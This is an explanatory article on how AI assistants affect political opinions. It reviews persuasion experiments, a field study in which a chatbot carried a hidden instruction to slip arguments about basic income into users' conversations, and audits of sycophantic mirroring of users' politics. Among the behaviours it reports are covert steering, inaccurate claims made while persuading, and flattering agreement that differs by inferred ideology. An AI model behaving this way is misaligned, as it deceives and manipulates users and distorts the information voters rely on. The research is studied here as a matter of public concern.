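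Elections can lead people to ask assistants about politics more often. In eight states that held primaries in May, the share of Claude conversations about politics rose from about 0.4% in April to 0.5%, while it barely changed in 22 states that voted later. Free Systems estimates that the primaries raised the share by about 20%. Zu found that the announcement of Trump's 2024 presidential victory made Americans' political conversations more opinionated, emotional and extreme, but not much more frequent.

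A small share of conversations can still involve many people. If 0.51% of conversations concern elections, each user has 20 conversations a month, and everyone is equally likely to raise the subject, about 10% of users will raise it at least once in a month. The true share would be lower because some people ask about politics every day and others never do. Still, the calculation shows how 13% of British voters could have asked chatbots about politics or current affairs in the month before an election, even though politics is a small part of chatbot use. The same calculation for voting recommendations gives only 0.2% of users.

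### How far a persuasive conversation moves people

Chatbots are quite persuasive when people discuss politics with them. Two months before the 2024 American election, Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 people talk to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of traditional advertisements in the previous two elections. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him.

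Shifts of this size rarely change a vote. A Trump voter who goes from 10 to 14 on a scale where 100 means complete support for Harris will still vote for Trump. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the chatbots seldom changed how people planned to vote, and that the effects had weakened but not disappeared a month later.

The effects were larger in similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their 2025 elections, where the chatbots moved opposition voters by about ten points. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that the biggest shift came in an experiment with 500 people on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelics. It also reports that people who knew less about politics were easier to persuade. Most Americans had known what they thought of Trump for years,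 but probably few had thought much about psychedelics. An assistant may therefore have the most influence on votes that get little attention.

Lin and colleagues' chatbots became much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied what makes chatbots persuasive on a much larger scale. They had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, for about nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The average persuasive conversation moved them 9.4 points. For the two models tested both ways, conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message.

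The researchers then compared ways of making a model more persuasive:

| Change | Extra persuasion (points) |
| --- | --- |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.59 |
| Replacing an older version of GPT-4o with a newer one | 3.50 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Having a second model pick the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.32 |
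| Giving the model information about the user | 0.43 |

Personal information made little difference, despite people's worries about political messages aimed at individuals. Facts mattered more. Across the strategies tested, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.30 points of extra persuasion. Telling a model to appeal to the user's moral values worked worse than just telling it to be persuasive.

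Combining the most effective methods produced an estimated shift of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. These conversations contained an average of 22.1 checkable claims, versus 5.6 in a typical one. At 0.30 points each, the 16.5 extra claims would account for about 5 of the 6.5 extra points. This is only a rough check, because the number of claims may be correlated with persuasion without causing it.

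Persuasive models were also less accurate. When told to use information, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, but only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations, almost 30% of claims were inaccurate. The false claims don't seem to explain the persuasion, because when Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it became no more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on both this study and the election experiments, thinks that a model eventually runs out of good facts and starts making things up.

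An assistant that answers a political question with many relevant facts is therefore doing much of what these chatbots did, even if its maker only wants it to be helpful. But the experimental chatbots chose facts to support one side. Their effects also faded. When the researchers recontacted people a month after they had talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained.

### Getting people to act

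A campaign can also win votes without changing anyone's mind, by getting more of its supporters to turn out. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether a chatbot could likewise get people to act, using eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The 14,779 British participants talked to a chatbot for about seven minutes and could then sign a petition by entering their name and email address on a separate website.

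People who had discussed the petition were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign it than people who had discussed something neutral. In a second experiment, the difference was 19.7 points. Participants also gave slightly more money to the organizations behind the petitions.

The methods that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. In the second experiment, giving information was among the best strategies for raising support for a petition but the worst of eight for getting people to sign it. It increased signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 points for a mixture of all the strategies, which did best. The chatbots mostly changed the opinions of people who had not supported the cause, while the signatures they gained came mostly from people who already did.

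The researchers found no correlation between effects on opinions and effects on signatures. But they compared only 15 versions of the conversation in the first experiment and eight in the second, so they could easily have missed a moderate correlation. Signing a petition at the end of a paid survey is also much easier than going out to vote. Still, an experiment that measures only opinions would miss any effect an assistant has on turnout. For example, a chatbot that reminds its user when the polls close and asks how she plans to get there might affect an election without telling her anything about the candidates.

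### Influence without an order to persuade

Unlike ordinary assistants, the chatbots in these experiments were instructed to persuade. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested whether merely reading an AI's account of the facts changes people's opinions. They gave 1,912 Americans short, factually accurate summaries of the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led to the first ethnic studies departments. Some people read summaries from Wikipedia, and others read ones written by GPT-4o.

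Participants then answered questions about related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate. The researchers scored their answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal):

| Summary | Average opinion |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, told to take a conservative view | 3.36 |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 |
| GPT-4o, told to take a liberal view | 3.67 |

Compared with Wikipedia, the default summaries moved opinion about half as far as the deliberately liberal ones did. The default summaries' effect was 0.14 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely opinions spread). On a bell curve, a shift of that size would move someone from the middle of the group past about 6% of its members.

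This effect is small and not very secure. When Shu and colleagues analyzed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, they found no clear difference between the default summaries and Wikipedia in any group. Comparing the summaries with Wikipedia also can't show which source was slanted. The researchers chose little-known events, and in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026), Daniel Karell said that a summary of the September 11 attacks would probably have had no effect. However, nobody was trying to persuade these readers, and they had no reason to be on their guard. The British experiment on political knowledge also found shifts when assistants weren't told to persuade, though search engines produced them too.

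The case is different when a company secretly gives its assistant a political side, because someone has chosen the direction. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, gave 299 Democrats and Republicans a version of GPT-3.5 with hidden liberal, conservative or neutral instructions. In one task, participants used it to learn about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. The biased versions generally moved people toward the bias, except where the neutral version also moved people that way or where they had little room to move further.

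In the other task, participants acted as a mayor dividing money between education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They made a first allocation, discussed it with a model and then revised it. On average, Democrats who talked with the conservative model moved 5.7% of the budget away from education and 5.5% towards veterans. Republicans who talked with the liberal model moved 6.6% away from public safety and 5.0% towards education.

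About 6% of participants asked the model for its opinion in the task where they learned about a subject, compared with 48% in the task where they settled a budget. People may therefore be more likely to ask for advice when they have to make a decision than when they are just curious. The experiment required everyone to send the model at least three messages per task, so it can't show how often a hidden bias would come up in ordinary use.

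### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla built their own chatbot to measure how far assistants move political opinions. They emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota and recruited 3,160, who were somewhat more Democratic and more interested in politics than voters in general. The chatbot could search the web, write code and hold spoken conversations. Participants could import their preferences from the assistant they normally used, and they spent four weeks getting used to the new one before the experiment began.

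For the next eight weeks, in August and September 2026, 1,422 of them used a version of the chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. It was told to mention the subject briefly, only where it fitted naturally, and at most once in a conversation. A user who asked how automation might affect her job, for example, could get a useful answer that included a sentence or two about basic income. The other participants used the same chatbot without the instruction. At the end, 632 of them, chosen at random, had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view of basic income. Everyone else had a conversation about autumn.

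Velez and colleagues picked basic income because they expected opinions on it to be easy to change. Politicians seldom discuss it, and it has had supporters in both parties. It also comes up naturally in conversations about money and work, whereas only 0.04% of conversations on the platform were about abortion. An AI company might also want to promote basic income, since the industry has studied it as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

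Even so, the chatbot had few chances to mention basic income. The researchers had expected the subject to come up for nearly everyone whose chatbot had the hidden instruction, but after five weeks it had come up for only a third. They then added an economics story to every user's daily news digest and put suggested questions about money and the economy on the home page. By the end, 60% of the group had had at least one conversation that mentioned basic income. Only 3.4% of the group's conversations mentioned it, although the researchers were paying people to have at least ten conversations a week.

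The hidden instruction had very little effect compared with the open argument:

| Measure | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average shift in opinion | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Votes moved in an imaginary referendum on $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

If opinions follow a bell curve, the overt conversation would move someone from the 50th percentile of the group to about the 64th, and the stealth persuasion would move her to about the 51st. The stealth effect is hard to distinguish from zero. Its 95% interval runs from about zero to 0.069 SD, and the interval for votes in the imaginary referendum runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points. The weekly surveys showed no clear effect at any stage and no sign that one was building.

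The models themselves could persuade people. In a separate test before the experiment, one conversation about basic income moved people by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek V3.2, the chatbot's standard model, and by 0.82 SD with Claude Sonnet 5, its more advanced one. Hidden instructions can evidently work too when the researchers supply the subject. In the third week of the practice period, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media and tried a similar hidden instruction. The chatbot told to be positive about social media moved opinion by 0.168 SD, and 0.101 SD remained three weeks later.

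### Separating reach from effect

The average of 0.034 SD includes many people who never met the argument. To estimate the effect on those who did, the researchers divided the average by the share of people whom the instruction had reached. For this they used a stricter measure than the 60% who saw any mention of basic income. They counted people who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued the side it had been assigned, a share that the hidden instruction raised by 51 percentage points:

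0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.067 SD

The published estimate is 0.068, presumably because the researchers divided unrounded figures. The method assumes that the instruction affected opinions only through these conversations and made nobody less likely to have one. Both assumptions seem reasonable here.

Limited reach explains only part of the difference between stealth and overt persuasion. The overt conversation had about 10.6 times the effect of the stealth treatment (0.36 / 0.034). The stealth messages reached only about half the group, which accounts for a factor of about 2 (1 / 0.51). The remaining factor of 5.4 (0.36 / 0.067) is due to their smaller effect on the people they did reach. If the chatbot had argued its side to everyone, and everyone had responded as those people did, the average effect would have been less than a fifth of that of the overt conversation.

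One reason is that the messages were short. In the median stealth conversation, the sentences that named basic income totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the median overt conversation. Fifty-four words leave little room for the long series of facts that made chatbots persuasive in the British experiments.

Another reason is that the researchers measured the overt effect as soon as the conversation ended, while a participant might have read the stealth messages weeks earlier. If the overt effect faded as it did in Britain, where about 40% was left after a month, it would fall from 0.36 to about 0.14 SD, only about twice the stealth effect on the people it reached. The stealth effect may have faded too. Among participants who had a conversation suited to the subject in the day before the final survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 SD, compared with 0.087 when the researchers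 included the whole week before the survey. These participants may have differed from the others in other ways, so the figures are only suggestive. The researchers had planned another survey a month later but dropped it because the stealth effect was so small, so nobody knows how long the overt effect lasted.

More stealth messages did not produce a larger effect. The researchers used conversations from the practice period to predict which participants would give the chatbot the most opportunities to persuade them. The top third averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third, but the top third's opinions moved no further.

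If 9% of an assistant's users had the overt conversation, the average effect across all users would be 0.09 × 0.36, or about 0.03 SD, roughly the same as eight weeks of stealth persuasion through the hidden instruction. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, expect cheap chatbots to help campaigns that can't afford much advertising. But voters have to choose to talk to a campaign's chatbot, while an advertisement can reach people who would never do that.

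### Did users notice?

Some participants seem to have noticed the stealth persuasion. Those whose chatbot had the hidden instruction rated it about 0.12 SD higher for bias and 0.13 SD higher for trying to persuade them, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it (about 0.11 SD each). The overt chatbot was far more obvious. Participants rated it 1.28 SD higher for bias and 1.55 SD higher for trying to persuade than the chatbot that discussed autumn.

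Velez and colleagues have limited evidence for their conclusion that a company that tried this could lose customers, though they may be right. The ratings differed by little more than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. People whose chatbot had the hidden instruction trusted it about as much as the others trusted theirs, and sent about as many messages. Because participants were paid, many would have kept using the chatbot whatever they thought of it, so the experiment can't show how many unpaid users would have left.

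Participants also knew that they were in a study and that they might see persuasive information. Ordinary users have had no such notice and might be slower to suspect their assistant. But a company has to worry about journalists and researchers as well as its users, and anyone who asks an assistant the same question every week could notice when basic income starts appearing in the answers.

### Obscure races, sought answers and a broad slant

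The experiment is the best evidence so far on what a hidden political instruction would do in ordinary use. But only 99 of the 1,422 people who received that instruction were neutral on basic income at the start. A voter choosing between two school board candidates may never have heard of either, and the ballot may not show their parties. The Massachusetts result suggests that she would be easier to sway. She is also more likely to consult an assistant, because she may have few other sources of information.

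This matters more in small electorates. Suppose 5,000 people vote for a school board, 10% of them ask the same assistant about the candidates, and its answers move one in ten of the people who ask from one candidate to the other. Those 50 switched votes would change the margin by 100 votes, or two percentage points. The same effects would change a presidential margin by as much, in percentage points, but they are much less likely there because most voters made up their minds long ago. Nobody has tested this in a field experiment on a local race.

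The experiment also didn't test answers to questions people had chosen to ask. In the stealth conversations, basic income came up as an aside in an answer about something else, and in the overt ones the researchers chose the subject. Mia Taylor photographed her ballot and asked Claude how to vote. She would presumably read the answer more carefully than an unrequested remark about basic income, and she had a reason to act on it within days. Velez and colleagues point out that people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, and that their opinions are usually the hardest to change. That would limit the effect on a contest for president or governor, but less so at the bottom of the ballot, where even someone who follows politics closely may have no opinion.

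A slant across many topics could reach far more people than an instruction about one policy. If an assistant consistently gave a little more space to one side's facts on taxes, crime, schools and immigration, the slant could appear in almost any of the 5.75% of Claude conversations that touch on politics or social issues, without the assistant steering the user towards anything. The slant could also arise without anyone intending it, as the history summaries suggest.

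No one knows whether the effects of such a slant would add up. The stealth experiment gives some reason to doubt that they would, since its effect did not grow over eight weeks and was no larger for people who encountered the argument more often. But the experiment repeated one case for or against basic income, whereas a slanted assistant could supply new facts on many subjects, all favoring the same side. Karell thinks that small effects like those of the history summaries might accumulate over many uses of a chatbot, but says this needs more research. Velez and colleagues note that a broad slant would also affect many answers, giving auditors more chances to detect it.

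A determined company could also go further than the researchers, who changed only the chatbot's instructions and kept those restrained. It could train its model to be persuasive, as Hackenburg and colleagues did, or give it slanted sources to search. Training increased persuasion by a few points at most in the British experiments, where everyone had a long political conversation. No one knows how much it would add to a 54-word remark.

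## What happens when an assistant mirrors or resists its user

In the basic income experiment, researchers decided in advance which side the chatbot would argue. An ordinary assistant has no such instruction, but it can still take a side by inferring the user's politics and shifting its answer towards them. A liberal and a conservative could then ask the same question and get different answers, each thinking they had consulted the same source.

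### Why models learn to agree

AI researchers call a model's tendency to agree with its user "sycophancy", and they trace it largely to training. The political scientist Joan Timoneda describes this training in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*. A model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection. It then learns from examples to respond to requests, so that it answers "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris" rather than another question. Next, people rank several of its answers to the same request from best to worst. The developer trains a second model to predict these rankings and adjusts the first model until its answers score well.

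Raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, and training can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. If raters choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time, a reward model trained on their choices will learn to score that answer higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. In the textbook version of this training, the assistant's odds of giving the agreeable answer rather than the other are multiplied by e^(score difference/*β*), where *β* limits how far the assistant can move from its starting point. With *β* at 0.1, an assistant that agreed half the time before training would agree 88% of the time afterward.

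Users' ratings can have the same effect. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering. It later said that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had probably contributed.

A developer can train against this habit, but on politics every alternative has a drawback. Journalists can quote a direct answer on abortion as the company's position, while a refusal leaves the user without help. Agreeing with everyone avoids both problems, and a user is unlikely to notice that the assistant does this because she sees only her own conversation.

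### An audit with scripted users

Timoneda calls a system's policy on political questions its "speech regime", and writes it as:

π(*e*, *s*, *τ* | *u*, *t*)

Given the topic (*t*) and what the system has inferred about the user's politics (*u*), the regime determines whether the system takes a position (*e*), which position it takes (*s*), and what it conveys in other ways (*τ*), such as through the wording of a refusal. A newspaper's editorial policy is the special case in which *u* makes no difference, because every reader gets the same text.

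Timoneda distinguishes five types of regime:

| Type | Who gets a position | Does the position depend on the user? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed position | Most users | No |
| Engager | Most users | Yes |
| Selective abstainer | Some users, depending on their views | Sometimes |
| Conditional engager | Few users | Yes |
| Abstainer | Few users or none | No |

An average score doesn't distinguish these types. If a refusal counts as 5 out of 10, an assistant that refuses everyone averages 5, and so does one that gives liberals a 10 and conservatives a 0.

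To find out which type each system was, Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations with six systems in 2026. Scripts simulated users who differed only in their randomly assigned political views. Over seven messages, the simulated user greeted the system, explained why they were raising the topic, stated their view with growing force, summed up and said thanks. They then asked a test question, such as "So should abortion be legal?", and pressed twice for a direct answer. The topics were abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and, as a control with nothing at stake, pineapple on pizza. Timoneda ran 50 conversations for each combination of system, topic and identity. In some conversations, the simulated user revealed nothing about themselves.

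Two language models scored the answers and agreed on how to classify 93.9% of them. They counted an answer as a refusal if it laid out both sides without endorsing either, so the refusals Timoneda reports include answers that OpenAI and Anthropic would consider properly reticent. The audit tested the systems without the standing instructions that companies add to their consumer apps. From Google, it tested Gemma, a model that others can download and build on, rather than the Gemini assistant.

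### Six systems on abortion

The table shows how the systems treated the two most extreme users. A score of 0 means abortion should be illegal in all cases, and 10 means it should be legal in all cases.

| System | Took a position: strong conservatives | Took a position: strong liberals | Average position: strong conservatives | Average position: strong liberals | Type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
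| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 90% | 4.82 | 8.40 | Engager |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 26% | 0.09 | 8.21 | Conditional engager |
| Grok 4.3 | 14% | 24% | 0.07 | 4.05 | Conditional engager |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 9% | 31% | 6.65 | 8.35 | Conditional engager |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35% | 5% | Moderate | Moderate | Selective abstainer |
| Gemma 4 | 0% | 0% | None | None | Abstainer |

GPT is the clearest case of mirroring. Its first answers averaged 6.79 with users who had revealed nothing, and shifted from that baseline by about a point and a half for strong liberals and two points for strong conservatives. DeepSeek's range was much wider, but its average for strong conservatives comes from only about two dozen answers. In the strictest check, Timoneda assumed that every refused answer would have weakened the pattern as much as possible. On abortion, only GPT still showed mirroring under that assumption.

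Claude almost never took a position except with strong conservatives. Timoneda rightly treats this as unequal treatment, but Claude may have been trying to moderate an extreme position rather than flatter these users. Although its replies to them just before the test question averaged 2.97, which looks like agreement, every one argued for exceptions, such as rape or ectopic pregnancy. Under the scoring rules, a reply that tells an absolutist to allow an exception to save the mother's life gets a 2 or 3, even though it disagrees with the user.

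Refusing the test question didn't always keep a system's views out of the conversation. DeepSeek declined about three-quarters of the direct questions on abortion, but its replies to users' earlier messages describing their views had already leaned towards those views. By the last of these messages, its replies averaged 2.92 for strong conservatives and 6.91 for strong liberals. Gemma refused every direct question, yet at one point its replies to strong liberals averaged 7.03. Grok did the opposite with strong liberals, telling them that the law should restrict abortion.

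A system's type could change with the topic. On Catalan independence, DeepSeek took a position with most users, and its average position ranged from 1.74 for firm unionists to 9.81 for firm supporters of independence. Claude refused nearly everyone, and Grok leaned unionist whoever was asking.

### Where the systems held firm

All six systems mirrored the user's views on pizza, including those that were most cautious about abortion. Timoneda concludes that developers chose to make the systems restrained on politics, because the systems can mirror users when nothing discourages it.

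On climate change, GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral told everyone that humans are causing serious warming. Their average answers to firm skeptics and firm believers differed by less than 0.2 points out of 10. Grok's answers averaged 6.78 for firm skeptics and 8.35 for firm believers. Most of its answers to skeptics accepted that humans cause warming but played down the danger, and roughly a quarter agreed with the skeptics outright. Gemma's answers were close to the science when it took a position, but it avoided taking one with skeptics almost half the time. All six systems condemned Nazism, and a user who thought history had judged the Nazis too harshly got essentially the same answer as a neutral user.

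These results fit the expert model of an assistant fairly well, because most systems treated a settled question as settled even when the user repeatedly signalled that she wanted a different answer.

Timoneda also tested whether a user's views on one subject would affect a system's answers on another she hadn't mentioned. The abortion conversations ended with a scripted question about whether people should have free access to guns. Only Grok's answers varied with the user's views on abortion. It gave a bare "yes" in 35% of its answers to strong opponents of abortion, compared with 6% or 7% of its answers to moderate opponents, undecided users and users who had revealed nothing. It never gave a bare "yes" to supporters of abortion rights.

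The test made such a spillover more likely, because the script had just asked the system to guess its politics. The result also depends partly on the scoring. One of the two judges gave a bare "yes" and a bare "no" the same score, and by that judge's scores alone the pattern could be due to chance. Counting the bare answers avoids this problem and shows a clear difference.

### Two releases of Grok

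Timoneda had run the same abortion script on Grok 3 in February 2026, five months before testing Grok 4.3. Grok 3 mirrored both liberal and conservative users. Its answers averaged 9.2 for strong liberals and 1.9 for moderate conservatives. It also took a position more readily with liberals. By the second request for a direct answer, it had taken one with 56% of strong liberals and 68% of moderate liberals.

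Grok 4.3 still mirrored conservatives but had stopped mirroring liberals. Its average score for strong liberals ranged from 3.9 to 4.7, depending on how often the script pressed it, while its average for strong conservatives was 0.83. These scores come from a single judge, so they differ slightly from those in the table above. Grok had also become more likely to take a position when talking with conservatives.

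If refusals count as 5, Grok's overall average fell only from 5.10 to 4.72, so an auditor who tracked that number would have seen little change. The direction of the change fits Elon Musk's public complaints about "woke" assistants, but the comparison can't show whether xAI intended the change. Nobody can repeat the test, since Grok 3 is no longer available.

### How an assistant reads its user

A user can reveal her politics by naming her group or by giving an opinion. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested the two separately on 13 models, using 450 invented policy dilemmas. Some models responded more to a label, such as a description of the user as a "Faith and Flag Conservative", and others responded more to a first-person opinion. The combined effect of a label and an opinion was usually smaller than the sum of their separate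 effects. For example, if a label shifted an answer by two points and an opinion by three, both together might shift it by four.

A user's political label alone can greatly change a model's answers. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026), six models answered survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ. With no information about the user, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70% to 77% of the 500 most partisan questions. When the question began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", the share fell to between 14% and 43%. When the user identified as a progressive Democrat, it rose to between 85% and 93%.

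The models shifted eight times as far to the right as to the left on the main measure, which compares whole distributions of answers. The gap is smaller when measured by the share of questions, where they moved 28 to 62 points to the right and 10 to 17 points to the left. They also had less room to move left, given where they started.

Törnberg and Schimmel suggest another reason: the models may already assume that an anonymous user is liberal. When asked which answer the person wanted to hear, the models picked the Democratic answer 75% of the time for an anonymous user, 87% for a declared progressive and 19% for a declared conservative. When asked who was likely to be posing the question, they nearly always described a researcher, pollster or academic. But a model's account of its own guesses may not match what drives its answers. Many of the models also cited the multiple-choice format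 as a clue, so someone who asks about taxes in ordinary language may not prompt the same guess.

*AI Pandering* (2026) used language models to play users who talked with ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety without ever stating their ideology. The assistants moved towards the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations. They recommended different news sources to liberals and conservatives, and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. The effect was strongest for extreme and confrontational users, and the assistants sometimes encouraged them to act on their views.

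Timoneda scored only GPT's verdict on vaccine safety and found that it barely changed from one user to another. *AI Pandering* also measured agreement, validation and confidence, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. An assistant could tell both a worried parent and a doctor that vaccines are safe, and still spend two paragraphs telling the parent that her doubts are reasonable.

### Mirroring in real accounts

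Scripted users state strong views and then immediately ask about the same subject, whereas real users may have mentioned politics once, months ago. The Algorithms+Elections Project, based at Princeton, tested how real users' past conversations affect ChatGPT's answers by having its 160 volunteers ask each election question four times from their own accounts. ChatGPT could draw on its memory of those conversations for only two of the four answers. Asking twice under each setting let the researchers separate the effect of memory from the ordinary variation in ChatGPT's answers.

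With memory on, the answers moved towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations, or slightly less than a tenth of a point on a scale from −3 to +3. The assistant's tone and sources hardly changed, so the difference probably came from what the answers emphasized. Some answers changed much more. A Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got a balanced answer with memory off but a recommendation to vote for the Democratic Senate candidate with it on.

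An average this small suggests that assistants usually mirror their users less than they did in the scripted audits, where the user's politics were obvious. Penn State researchers likewise found that mirroring increased when a model could accurately infer the user's views from the conversation. Mirroring could therefore increase as assistants remember more about their users.

An MIT group's LLM Election Observatory sends the same election questions to several chatbots every few days, varying the user's location, party and identity, to track how answers vary by user over time (Abazorius, 2026, *Q&A*). In September the researchers said it was too early for firm conclusions about bias, according to Hsu in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*. The Princeton team thinks audits of this kind miss how people use chatbots. However, repeating the questions would help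 such audits catch a change like the one between the two Grok releases.

### What agreement does to people

Steve Rathje and colleagues ran three experiments with 3,285 Americans to study agreeable chatbots (*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*). In the first, 1,083 people had a short conversation with one of four versions of GPT-4o. One version affirmed the participant's view on gun control, one challenged it, one had no special instructions, and one talked about dogs and cats (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*).

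*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that, compared with a conversation about pets, an agreeable chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and their certainty 4.04 points higher. A challenging chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. GPT-4o without special instructions had no significant effect on extremity, so these results show what a strongly mirroring assistant would do, not what GPT-4o did by default.

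The second experiment extended the test to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third, with 1,183 people, separated the facts a chatbot gave from the validation it offered. Agreeable and challenging chatbots differed in how they affected the extremity of people's views only when they gave facts. Validation made the conversation more enjoyable but did little to make views more extreme.

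True facts can badly mislead a voter if an assistant picks only those that favour one side. Suppose she is 50% sure that a policy works, and each favourable fact she reads is twice as likely to turn up if it works than if it doesn't. After three such facts, her odds are 8 to 1, so she should be 89% sure. But if the assistant picked those facts because she seemed to like the policy, they would have turned up whether it worked or not, and she should still be 50% sure.

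*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) makes this argument formally and tests it with 557 people who tried to find a hidden rule. An ordinary chatbot inflated their confidence about as much as one told to confirm their guesses. That differs from the result on gun control, perhaps because people testing a new guess are easier to reassure than people who settled their opinion years ago. If so, mirroring would matter most on obscure ballot measures, where voters are forming a first impression.

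### Agreement from outside the party

A party cue can also confirm what a voter already thinks, but she knows where it comes from and can discount it. If an assistant has inferred that she is a Democrat and agrees with her, she may count its support as an independent endorsement. In Rathje's experiments, people thought the agreeable chatbots were unbiased and the challenging ones highly biased, so they are unlikely to discount an assistant's agreement.

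*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* tested the effects of a chatbot's party and its agreement with the user separately. The experiment gave 1,983 Democrats and Republicans a chatbot that presented itself as a member of their own party or the other one, and that agreed or disagreed with them on an issue they had chosen. Among people whose chatbot agreed with them, those with a chatbot from the other party had a 5.29-point smaller gap in warmth towards the two parties than those with one from their own party, and they perceived a 9.64-point smaller gap between the parties on the issue.

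But the four versions made no measurable difference to people's own positions, and nearly all the other effects were gone a month later. This is some reason to doubt that agreement from outside the party is especially powerful. The test was indirect, because every chatbot declared a party and everyone discussed politics. None of these experiments makes the comparison that matters most here, between a party cue and an unlabelled assistant that mirrors its user.

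### Disagreement from an expert

An assistant that resists its user is more like a doctor who tells a patient that her favourite remedy doesn't work. The doctor's advice is credible partly because agreeing would have been easier. Disagreement from an assistant known for pleasing people could be credible for the same reason. Suppose the assistant agrees with 80% of users who are right and 60% of those who are wrong. A user who was 50% sure she was right should be 57% sure if it agrees with her, but only 33% sure if it disagrees.

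Users don't seem to reason this way. They see a chatbot that challenges them as biased, and they also trust it less. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), participants rated an opposing chatbot lower than the others for trust and conversation quality, yet it shifted their opinions more. Similarly, in the experiments on conspiracy theories, evidence changed the minds of people who had little trust in AI. Unlike a doctor, who can rely partly on her credentials, an assistant that resists its user apparently has to rely mostly on its arguments.

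In a single conversation, a resisting assistant can probably change a voter's position more than a mirroring one can. The persuasive chatbots in the British experiments moved people by 9.4 points on average, while a mirroring assistant mostly leaves people's positions unchanged but makes them more certain. That extra certainty can still affect a vote. In Lupia and McCubbins's model, a voter with equal stakes either way stops listening to a source she trusts at 70% once she is more than 70% sure herself. If certainty in Rathje's experiments worked like a probability, a four-point rise would take her from 68% to 72%, past the point where the source could change her vote.

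Mirroring may also have more influence overall because people prefer it. Rathje's participants consistently chose agreeable chatbots over challenging ones. In his first experiment, the agreeable chatbot made attitudes 2.68 points more extreme, and the challenging one made them 2.28 points less extreme. If, for example, 80% of people used the agreeable kind and 20% the challenging kind, attitudes would become about 1.7 points more extreme on average (0.8 × 2.68 − 0.2 × 2.28).

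### Adapting the tone or the substance

If one-sided facts are what make views more extreme, a company could remove the flattering tone that people often object to in its assistant's answers and still leave most of the problem in place. Research on personal quarrels suggests something similar. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In their experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with an agreeable model made people less willing to repair a conflict. A neutral tone made no difference, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*.

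An assistant can therefore adapt its tone without doing much harm. On rent control, it could be warmer with a tenant who is afraid of eviction than with an economics student. It could also give the tenant the example of a family whose rent is about to rise, and give a landlord the example of a small building that needs a new roof. But it should tell both the tenant and the landlord, with the same confidence, that San Francisco's tenants stayed longer under rent control and that their landlords rented out fewer homes.

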